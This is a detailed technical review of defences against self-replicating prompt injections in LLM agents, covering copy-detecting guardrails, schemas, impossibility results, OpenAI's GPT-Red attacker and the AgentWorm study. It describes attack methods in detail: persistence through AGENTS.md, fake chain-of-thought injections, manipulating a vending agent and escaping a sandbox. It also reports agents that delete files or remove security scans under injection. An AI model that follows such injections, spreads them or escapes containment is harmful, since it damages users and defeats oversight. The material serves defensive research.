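Cohen and colleagues describe the guardrail as robust to unfamiliar worms. At the default threshold this is mostly true for Enron mail, but the guardrail's perfect detection doesn't carry over to the new tests. In three of the five, a few infected drafts scored so low that any threshold catching them would also flag more than 80 percent of the harmless drafts. In the test with the 20 other jailbreaks, such a threshold would flag nearly half. Performance at the default threshold fell most when the mail changed, even though the prompt was the one the classifier had trained on. A company would probably have to adjust the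 guardrail to its own correspondence.

The misses at the default threshold could be enough to let an outbreak grow. In the conference version of their study, Cohen and colleagues report that each infected assistant compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days. If every assistant had the guardrail and every user heeded its warnings, a detection rate of 93.6 percent would cut those 20 infections to about 1.3, which is still enough for the infection to grow. The guardrail would have to catch more than 95 percent of infected drafts to bring the number below 1. Even that might not be enough, since the poisoned email stays in the store after the first few days and can infect later drafts. The guardrail's highest scores point to the email that the draft resembles, so the program could also remove that email from the store, but Virtual Donkey only warns the user.

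Some of DonkeyRail's published error rates are also wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, recalculated them from the stored test data and found that the software had estimated the rates at fixed thresholds by interpolation instead of counting the drafts above and below each threshold. The main classifier's false-positive rate at the default threshold was 29 in 1,500, or 1.9 percent, not the published 2.2 percent. For one simpler classifier, the published rate of 50 percent should have been 1.5 percent.

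A more serious problem is that, in several of the datasets, the code labelled drafts as infected whenever they contained one fixed phrase from the original prompt, and only then. DonkeyRail also looks for copied text, so testing it against these labels cannot reveal an infection that spreads in other words.

### Quotations and altered copies

People often copy text for ordinary reasons. Suppose a 200-word email contains a 40-word injection. The email has 196 sequences of five consecutive words, and a reply that copies only the injection shares 36 of them, or 18 percent. A harmless reply that quotes an entire 200-word email shares all 196, so any overlap threshold low enough to catch the worm will also flag the quotation. Flagging only medium scores wouldn't help, because a reply that quotes one harmless 40-word paragraph also shares 36 sequences.

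The Enron test did not expose this weakness because the harmless drafts were new replies and nobody had asked the model to quote anything. Xiao included requests to quote and also changed the definition of an infected reply. An email assistant received a message with a ticket number, along with ten stored records. One record contained an injection that asked for a harmless sum based on the ticket number and told the assistant to pass the procedure on. Xiao gave the assistant's reply to a second agent and that agent's reply to a third, each with a new ticket number. The first reply counted as infected only if both later agents produced the right sum for their own tickets, which they could not do by copying an earlier answer.

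Xiao tried 72 versions of the injection that differed in wording, order or format. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies, 19 of the 72 first replies were infectious. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these, a detection rate of 58 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 77 percent). At that rate, the 20 new infections in the earlier example would fall only to about eight. GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out the injected sum, so its replies contained nothing for the detector to catch.

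DonkeyRail also checked 192 harmless replies from each model, divided equally among four tasks.

| What the user asked for | Luna replies flagged | Sol replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| A paraphrase of a record | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| A word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Reuse of a whole template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Sol triggered more false alarms than Luna because it more often reproduced the requested text in full. It did so in 93 of the 96 quotation and template tasks, compared with 30 for Luna, and DonkeyRail flagged all of those complete replies. If the email program had blocked flagged replies, Sol would have completed 93 tasks instead of 188.

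These false-positive rates are not an estimate for real mail, because half of Xiao's tasks called for copying. The detection rate comes from only 19 replies and variations of a single arithmetic task. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem in the experiment. Xiao set it high enough that DonkeyRail flagged none of a separate set of 192 harmless Luna replies. On the test replies, which used new templates, it still flagged 15 of 192 and caught only one of the 19 infectious replies. In this experiment and an earlier round combined, a randomly chosen infectious reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one in 53 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

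Neither study used prompts optimised to evade the guardrail. Xiao chose the 72 versions beforehand without checking how they scored. The eight misses came from ordinary variation, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. Some attackers already design prompts whose instructions survive summarising, even though it removes most of the original wording.

Forwarded messages are even harder to screen, because a user may ask an agent to send a colleague a message without knowing that it contains an injection. The agent then sends a complete copy with the user's authorisation. Many mail programs also add the earlier correspondence below a reply after the model has finished its draft, so a guardrail that checks only the draft will miss any injection copied this way. Checking the whole message for copied text would flag almost every reply.

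### Infections without copied text

A draft can pass on an injection without containing it. A program that counts five-word sequences treats a link as at most one word, but the linked page may hold the entire injection. A recommendation to install an add-on can also pass on an injection if the add-on's files contain it. An email program could remove links or permit only approved addresses, but many legitimate messages would lose something their recipients need.

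The guardrail also has to cover every place the agent can write. Virtual Donkey checks email drafts, so it misses an injection that an agent copies into a memory file, a shared document or a code comment.

A large language model used as a guardrail can consider an action's purpose as well as the words it repeats. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in agent skills, tested this on 200 recorded runs. Before each step, the guardrail model read the user's task, the skill's files and the agent's previous steps, then decided whether to allow the next one. In the two attack settings, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4 and 12 percent of successful attacks, but it blocked 42 and 40 percent of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36 and 44 percent of successful attacks and blocked 26 and 14 percent of the other runs. Some of these blocked runs may have contained a failed attack, so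 not every block was necessarily a mistake, but few companies would accept an agent that stops in two out of five such runs.

### False alarms when infections are rare

If a mail system handles a million messages and 100 of them are infected, a guardrail with Virtual Donkey's best published figures would catch all 100. It would also flag 1.5 percent of the rest, about 15,000 harmless messages, so only about one warning in 150 would be genuine.

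Virtual Donkey leaves the decision to the user, and a user who has dismissed dozens of false warnings will probably dismiss the real one too. An agent that sends mail without supervision has no user to ask, so the program must either block the 15,000 harmless messages or queue them for somebody to read.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on how common infections are, so a benchmark figure can mislead. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that watch agents for harmful actions. The best one caught 95.4 percent of harmful runs and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. Since 8.1 percent of the test runs were harmful, about 60 percent of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates and only 100 harmful runs in a million, fewer than one alert in 500 would be correct.

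During a large outbreak, however, most of Virtual Donkey's warnings would be genuine. Its published rates imply a figure of 88 percent if a tenth of all messages were infected. Its warnings are therefore least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when stopping the spread would be easiest.

### Structured output between agents

Agents that work together often need to exchange only a few facts. A developer can require them to use a schema, a fixed form that lists the permitted fields and the values each may contain. For example, an agent that reads mail might send a scheduling agent only a date, a time and a yes or no. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects anything else, so the first agent can't pass an injection on to the second, even if it obeyed the injection itself.

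With 365 possible dates, 96 quarter-hours in a day and two possible answers, the first agent can send only 365 × 96 × 2 = 70,080 different messages. The developer knows all of them in advance, and none contains an instruction to copy anything, so an adaptive attacker cannot get past this check by rewording the injection.

The protection weakens when the schema includes a free-text field, such as "notes" or "subject", because an injection can fit there. A length limit makes this harder, but a short link may be enough for an attack. The fields also have to describe facts rather than choose actions. If the form lets the first agent name a recipient or request that a document be forwarded, an attacker who controls that agent can do harm with valid entries. A schema also can't detect false values, so the attacker could still change a meeting time from two o'clock to four.

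CaMeL, a research system for protecting agents from prompt injection, uses schemas in this way. As Xiao describes it, a model without tools reads the untrusted text and puts what it finds into predefined fields, while a separate model plans the work from the user's request alone. Xiao did not test CaMeL. The main drawback of such a design is that it restricts what agents can do. An assistant that writes letters or summarises reports has to produce prose, which its recipients' agents will read.

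### What the impossibility proofs imply

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen, who is not the Cohen of the Morris II study, proved that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that ran the detector on itself, spread if the result was "harmless", and did nothing if the result was "virus". Either result would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

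The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It does not show that any particular virus is undetectable, or that detectors make many mistakes on the programs people use. A detector that is allowed to flag harmless programs can catch every virus, for example by flagging everything.

Cohen's proof also does not transfer directly to self-replicating prompts. Whether a text replicates depends on the model that reads it. For one fixed model with limits on the length of its input and output, a defender could in principle run the text in every possible context and see whether the model copies it. There are too many contexts to do this in practice, but that is a different obstacle from the one Cohen found. His result applies more closely to agents that can write and run programs of any length.

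Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, extend this kind of reasoning to the output of language models. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and assume that the model can produce any finite text. Under these assumptions, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden text and passes every other one exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in a finite time whether a text is forbidden. Such a program could serve as the guardrail, and a perfect guardrail would itself provide a way to decide every case.

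If the policy is undecidable, every guardrail misjudges infinitely many texts. But Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a guardrail may still work well in ordinary use. A ban on texts that contain a listed phrase is decidable, as is any policy over a finite set of messages, such as the 70,080 in the scheduling example. A ban on programs that do harm when run is undecidable in general, but a monitor that can see and stop each action before it happens can enforce a ban on specific actions exactly.

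*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Such a filter doesn't have enough time to uncover a disguised instruction that the model can uncover. The proof constructs a model with this property, so it doesn't establish that today's commercial models have it, and it leaves open what a slower filter could achieve. The result is still a reason to doubt that detectors using very little computation can ever be reliable against every attacker.

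For email, missing information may matter more than either limit on computation. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that an attacker can always supply a false claim that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate. A message might say that the accounts department has a new address and needs copies of this month's invoices. A company could check the claim against its records or ask the user, but each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. The main version of the argument is informal and applies to policies that must stop every such attack without blocking any legitimate request.

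Xiao demonstrated the problem with 64 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the task, the stored contact details and the proposed reply were identical, but the user's organisation allowed the disclosure in one case and prohibited it in the other. Any guardrail that sees only the text and gives the same verdict on identical text will get exactly half of the 128 cases right, however capable it is. A program with access to the organisation's policy got all 128 right, as expected, because the policy stated the answer in each case and the text did not.

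## Instructing and training the model to refuse

Besides filtering, developers can try to make the model itself ignore an injection and carry on with the user's task. They can add text to the context, such as a label on each message or a rule about suspicious requests, or, with more effort, train the model on attacks until it stops obeying them. Both methods work at the second step of the copying loop, where the agent obeys the text, and like filters they lower *p*.

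### Labelling messages from other agents

In a team of agents, one agent's output usually becomes part of the next one's context, where it can look just like a request from the user. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) proposed a simple remedy called LLM tagging. The program that passes messages between agents puts the sender's name in front of each message to show the receiving model that the text came from another agent. An infected agent can't leave the tag out, because the program adds it.

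The researchers tested simulated teams in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing an injection. The other agents, such as a summariser and an editor, then worked on its output in turn. Most of the attacks were meant to make the last agent show the user a scam or a malicious link while hiding the injection.

Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5 percent. A tag gives the source of a message but no instruction about what to do with it, and models obey injections even in text that the developer has clearly introduced as an email. Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. Attacks succeeded in 3 percent of cases with an added instruction never to modify the user's instructions, in 16 percent with sandwiching, and in none with marking, a form of spotlighting.

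That last result may not hold against other attacks. Marking without tagging also stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari revised their injection to counter it, 76 percent of attacks succeeded. They describe no such revision against marking and tagging together. They also wrote all their attacks by hand, and acknowledge that automatically generated ones can bypass defences of this kind.

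The percentages are dated because they come from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but one observation may still hold. GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to infect than the more capable GPT-4o, but seldom because it recognised the attack. Among the failed self-replicating attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often did nothing or made a mistake. Such failures can stop a prompt from spreading, but a capable model will copy it accurately unless it refuses.

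### Safety instructions and planted memories

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated laboratory whose agents worked together on shared tasks while an attacker controlled one of them. Malicious instructions spread from that agent to others over several hops. They tried two kinds of defence, each in two versions. The first was a general safety instruction, which researchers have also tested against the injection in *AgentWorm*. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory of receiving malicious input and handling it safely, which gave the model an example of its own supposed behaviour to imitate.

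Both kinds reduced the spread, and the agents carried out fewer malicious instructions. But Peigné and colleagues found that the defences also tended to make the agents worse at working together, which is the "tax" in the title. An agent that is wary of strange requests from other agents will probably refuse some legitimate ones, which a team depends on. The study is from early 2025, so both effects may be larger or smaller with current models. The trade-off is likely to remain, because an unusual request from another agent can be either an attack or a change of plan.

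A vaccine can only work if it is in the context when the injection arrives. In another experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in pairs. Before each conversation, the software retrieved three memories for each agent, based partly on how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o gave an ordinary injection an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the injection was also written to influence the rating, it scored 10 and infected all the agents in a town of ten in about five turns. In a system like this, the attacker's text could push a vaccine out of the context.

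### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. The program labels each part of the context with its rank, and training teaches the model to act on the labels. Finding enough attacks to train on is difficult. A model trained on a fixed collection learns to resist the patterns in it but may remain vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues broke trained defences that had this weakness.

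GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, is meant to supply new attacks for as long as the training lasts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how the company trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by competing. Each round has six steps:

1. The training software picks a defending model, a task for it, and a place for the injection. This is usually one tool result, such as the body of an email, or a few ordinary files.
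2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. It writes a text, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the text.
3. GPT-Red submits its final version. If this breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
4. The software inserts the text, and the defender continues with its task.
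5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that they repeat what earned a reward.

The defender's reward depends partly on completing the user's task, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) that the training did not affect the normal capabilities of its new model, GPT-5.6. The company also tested for needless refusals and concluded that the model had not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests.

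In early trials with a single defender, the attacker converged on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. It started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power to train it as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Early in the run, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it wrote what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's own reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own earlier decision. Labels can therefore fail, because the defender treated the text as its own even though it arrived in a tool result, the lowest rank in the hierarchy.

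#### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in its own copy of a 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13 percent.

Practice accounts for part of this gap. When GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did considerably better when it could first test its texts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, so the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is the better tester in general.

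GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took messages from customers on Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

#### Where GPT-5.6 still fails

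OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The table shows the main results from the announcement and the paper. In a direct injection, the user writes the attack to override the developer's rules. A self-replicating prompt normally arrives as an indirect injection.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Type | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Direct | 0.05% |
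| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Direct | 4.1% (94.8% against GPT-5.1) |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | Indirect | None, after correction of one grading error |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Indirect | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Indirect | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

The most impressive figure, 0.05 percent, is the least relevant to self-replicating prompts because it applies to direct injections. The perfect score on human-written attacks is also weak evidence, because the people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, which didn't exist yet.

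The fourth row is more informative because GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 before submitting an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of "stronger" injections against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 3.8 percent, which fits the paper's figure. OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards in its products, so the same attacks should succeed less often against those products.

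The results in the last row are the least reassuring, because they suggest that GPT-5.6 resists unfamiliar attacks less well than familiar ones, although Wallace and colleagues point out that grading errors account for some of the failures. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding, in which agents edit files and run programs, out of the training.

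All the new attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, which also wrote injections for the training. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, and no independent team with comparable resources appears to have published a test of GPT-5.6. Nasr, who led the study that broke the earlier trained defences, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, so OpenAI at least knows how such defences fail.

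The training leaves another gap because GPT-Red could change tool results and ordinary files but not privileged ones, such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions that an agent loads when it starts work. This restriction is reasonable for a first infection, since a stranger can't normally edit that file. But an infected agent may be able to edit it, and a later session would then load the injection with the authority of the user's own instructions, giving a model that follows the hierarchy faithfully a reason to obey it.

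OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. Such a request may fit the user's task so well that the model detects no conflict between higher- and lower-ranked instructions.

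### Self-replicating injections in OpenAI's tests

While training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red in June 2026, OpenAI also looked for injections that copy themselves. It published the results on 25 September in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". According to CBINEWS, OpenAI gave an attacking model the usual kinds of goal and also required the injection to make the target repeat it in a public output channel, such as an outgoing email. The tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training environments, especially those in which an agent uses connectors, which link it to services such as mail and calendars.

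In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book the next session. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the injected instructions to the recipient. The attacker's task was harmless, but the copying is hard to defend against because a model trained to refuse it would have to refuse an ordinary quotation.

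Other cases did more damage. One user asked an agent to make an Excel workbook from a dataset that contained a fake system warning. The agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the injection into a file. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports another test in which the injection imitated the summary that an agent's software writes when a long session no longer fits in the context. The agent removed a security scan from a program's build script. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, lists code comments as another carrier.

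The most elaborate case took place on Slack. The agent found a series of apparently relevant messages, each leading it to the next and a little further from the user's task, rather than one open command. It eventually sent "froges", tokens of recognition for colleagues, to recipients the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection. OpenAI calls this a multi-hop attack, but the hops were between messages read by one agent, not between agents.

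A GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, which worked on a model also based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack attack, the larger GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target, with the attacker running in OpenAI's Codex software for coding agents. So at least the Slack attack did not require a model with GPT-Red's special training.

The evidence is narrower than the title of OpenAI's post may suggest. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real email and deleted no real files. Cross also points out that the published examples show only one agent reproducing the injection. They don't show whether a second agent would obey the copy and make another. Morris II had already gone further in that respect, although with older models. OpenAI's new result is that an automated search can find such texts for much newer models, and for agents that edit files and post messages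 as well as draft mail. The press accounts give no success rate for any of the attacks, so there is no value of *p* to put into the formula for R.

OpenAI has since made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training. It expects future models to resist self-replicating injections better because they will have been trained on them, but it has reported no measurement of the improvement. The results for GPT-5.6 don't provide one either, since the goals that Wallace and colleagues give as examples are data theft, running untrusted code and destructive actions, with no mention of copying. A useful test would compare models trained with and without the new goal and pass their outputs to a second agent, as Xiao did with GPT-6 Luna, to see whether the copies work.

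CBINEWS suggests that the training could backfire by teaching models to pass injections on less visibly instead of refusing them, but it offers no evidence for this. In self-play, though, a defender would still earn its reward if it passed on an injection in a form the checks missed.

### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

If every attempt against GPT-5.6 had the same independent 3.8 percent chance, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be

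1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ

For 20 attempts this gives 1 − 0.962²⁰, or about 54 percent. For 100 attempts it gives 98 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. The 3.8 percent is an average over different scenarios, some of which are probably much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 38 percent chance of success in one scenario in ten and no chance in the rest. The average is still 3.8 percent, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario succeeds only about 10 percent of the time, and further attempts hardly help.

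Learning has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues found that, given the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise its text after each response than when it made separate attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. In a test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red could also apply what it had learned on one task to the next. It kept making progress on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5, working under the same conditions, had stalled. The actual figure could therefore be higher or lower than the calculated 54 percent.

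For a self-replicating prompt, the attempts are also related because every infected agent sends out nearly the same text. Suppose 38 texts in 1,000 always work on a model and the others never do. An attacker who sends a random text to agents running that model has a 3.8 percent chance of infecting them all and otherwise infects none. But an attacker with access to the model can test texts in private, as GPT-Red did before it approached the vending machine, and release one that works. If each infected agent reaches five others and stays infectious for one cycle, R calculated from the average success rate is 5 × 0.038 × 1 = 0.19, but R for the released text is 5 because that text always works.

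Real texts are less extreme than this, since whether one works also depends on each recipient's model and what they have asked their agent to do. When OpenAI took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, many failed. A prompt that spreads well among agents with the same model may therefore stop when it reaches an agent with a different one. Better training in a new model doesn't protect agents that still run on older models, and GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

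## Sandboxing the agent and protecting the files it reloads

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It limits what the agent can do if it obeys an injection despite filters and training. Against a self-replicating prompt, a sandbox is mainly useful for keeping an infected agent from saving the injection where a later session will load it. This shortens *D*, how long an agent stays infectious, and an attacker can't get around the restriction by rewording the injection.

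### What a sandbox separates

A sandbox usually has its own file system, so the agent can access only the folders the owner has put there. Programs the agent starts in the sandbox can't inspect or stop programs outside it, and the owner can cap how much memory the sandboxed programs use. The sandbox may have no network connection, or one that reaches only approved addresses.

Sandboxes differ in how strongly they separate the agent from the host computer. A container, which developers often create with Docker, has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, which takes more memory but leaves a program inside fewer ways to reach the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* covers the options for its coding agent, Claude Code, from a sandbox around single commands to a separate virtual machine.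 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the protection depends on how well the developer has built the sandbox.

A sandbox's protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its central program, the Gateway, connects the model to its tools and to messaging services such as Telegram and Discord. In the setup described in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* guide, the tools run in the sandbox and the Gateway stays on the host. An injection can therefore still reach the model in an incoming message, and the model's reply can still go out. Only the commands and file changes move into the sandbox. The guide calls this "not a perfect security boundary".

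### The files that an agent loads again

A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so agents keep notes in files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for the agent's manner and limits, and USER.md for the owner's preferences. OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session. It also has a folder of skills and a long-term memory file, which, according to the page, is only for the owner's private sessions. The agent edits many of these files itself. If a user mentions that they never take meetings before ten, the agent can write this down and act on it the following week.

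Once an injection gets into one of these files, the agent reloads it from there, and the attacker doesn't have to send it again. *AgentWorm* found that OpenClaw loaded the files without checking who had written them. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) points out that an injected line is also difficult to trace, because the message that planted it may be gone by the time the line does any harm.

To measure the effect, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected OpenClaw to working Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to get it to leak private data, send money or delete files. With clean files, these attempts succeeded 24.6 percent of the time, averaged across four models. Planting material in the agent's memory, its rule and persona files, or its skills raised the average to between 64 and 74 percent, depending on which of these was altered. The models accepted between 87.5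 and 100 percent of the malicious memory entries. The test software sent its prompts over Telegram, a channel that OpenClaw uses to talk to its owner, so a stranger writing in a group chat might succeed less often.

### How AgentWorm spreads

Zhang, Wei and colleagues built *AgentWorm* to show that an injection can use these files to spread. The attacker in their study can post in a channel where the agent takes part, publish a skill, or put up a web page, but has no access to the agent's computer or its model. An infection has three phases:

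1. **Persistence.** The agent copies the injection into AGENTS.md. One part goes among the instructions for starting a session and another among the rules for replying to messages.
2. **Execution.** OpenClaw loads the file at the next start, and the agent carries out the attacker's task.
3. **Propagation.** When the agent next takes part in a shared channel, the altered rules make it pass the injection on to the agents there.

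The infected agent can pass the injection to another agent by sharing a link to a web page that contains it, recommending a skill whose setup instructions contain it, or sending the text directly in a message. If the other agent hesitates, the infected one continues the conversation for up to eight turns and can restart it twice.

The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network and tested five models. They tested each model on all three routes, combined with three tasks for the attacker: collecting details about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from a web address. They ran each of the 45 combinations 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. They checked persistence by reading AGENTS.md on the host. They checked execution by restarting the agent and looking for a file that the task leaves behind. They checked propagation by sending the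 agent an ordinary request in a new channel and looking for the injection in its reply. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

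The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials overall, with rates of 82 percent through skills, 55 percent through direct messages and 51 percent through web pages. GLM-5 resisted direct messages and web pages fairly well, but the skill attack succeeded in 90 percent of its trials. Agents normally follow a skill's setup instructions, so the request is less unusual there than in a message from another agent.

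Persistence was the hardest phase for the attacker. Across the five models, 23 percent of trials failed there, often because the model refused to edit the file. Persuasion overcame some of this resistance, and DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 54 percent after the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three.

The researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and the injection was still in the file for all 90 at the end. On average, the agents carried out the attacker's task again after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route. In a separate test of chains with up to five hops, the infection travelled an average of 4.8 hops by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. A link leads every agent to the same page, but a model has to rewrite a direct message at each hop, and the wording grew vaguer along the way.

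Real channels would probably slow the spread because they carry messages from people as well as agents. The injection would compete with more text, and somebody might notice a message from one agent instructing another to rewrite its rules. Also, none of the five models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Comparing the defences

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attack against written safety rules, restrictions on commands, and a container sandbox. They left out Nemotron-3-Super and ran 180 trials for each version of each defence.

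| Defence | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Strictest written rules | – | – | – | 37% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Container sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

#### Written rules

The researchers took their rules from templates and guides that OpenClaw users had published, and tested three levels of strictness. General advice to be careful lowered the attack success rate from 65 to 55 percent. A further rule to treat emails, web pages and other people's messages as data lowered it to 53 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance in 180 trials. An explicit ban on changing the agent's own files at the request of a message, web page or skill reduced it more clearly, to 37 percent, though half of the attacks through skills still worked.

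When the strictest rules failed, it was usually because the rule and the injection had ended up in the same file. The model gave them equal weight and followed the injection because it was more specific and set out in steps. At a rate of 37 percent, an infected agent that writes to five others would still infect about 1.85 of them. The real number could be higher, because the 37 percent excludes agents that pass on the injection without carrying out the attacker's task.

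#### Command restrictions and the asymptomatic carrier

OpenClaw can limit the agent to a list of approved commands or remove its command tool altogether. The researchers tested both settings, using a list of six read-only commands for the first. None of the attacker's tasks ran under either setting.

The infection still spread almost as well as before. OpenClaw has a separate tool for writing files, and the agent used it to copy the injection into AGENTS.md without running a command. It then passed the injection on in ordinary replies. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier", because it spreads the infection without showing the harm. Even without an added defence, Kimi-K2.5 often acted as a carrier, refusing to run the attacker's command after a restart but still passing on the injection. This is why its propagation rate in the first table is higher than its execution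 rate.

An owner could easily mistake a carrier for a protected agent. Nothing goes wrong on the owner's computer, so the owner has less reason to inspect the files, while other people's agents with no command restrictions catch the infection and suffer the damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the carrier itself could do damage later if the owner loosens the restrictions, or if the attacker's task needs only tools that are still allowed.

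If an owner removes an agent's file-writing tools but leaves its command tool, the agent can still write to files by running commands. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* page warns that blocking the file tools doesn't make commands read-only. To protect a file, the owner has to block every way of writing to it.

#### The container sandbox

A sandbox protects the files an agent reloads by moving all of its tools into a container at once. With OpenClaw's sandbox on, both commands and file writes took effect inside the container, so no change reached the real AGENTS.md and the infected agent restarted with a clean file. The attack failed in all 180 trials, across every model, route and task tested.

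More trials would add little, because the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Even if the agent follows every instruction in the injection, the real file stays the same. The filters and training methods don't offer this assurance, because they all rely on a model or program classifying text correctly.

### What the zero does not cover

With the command restrictions, the success rate was also zero, but the propagation rate was 70 percent. The sandbox did better, with zero in every phase. However, its propagation score depends on how the researchers measured it. They looked for the injection in a new channel once it was already in AGENTS.md, so an agent with a clean file had nothing to pass on and scored zero.

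A prompt can spread within a single session without the file. An agent can read an injection in a message and include it in its reply while the injection is still in the context. The Gateway delivers that reply from outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Configuration* page also lists a tool for sending messages to other sessions among those allowed inside the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an injection written to spread this way, but Morris II did spread without the model writing to any file.

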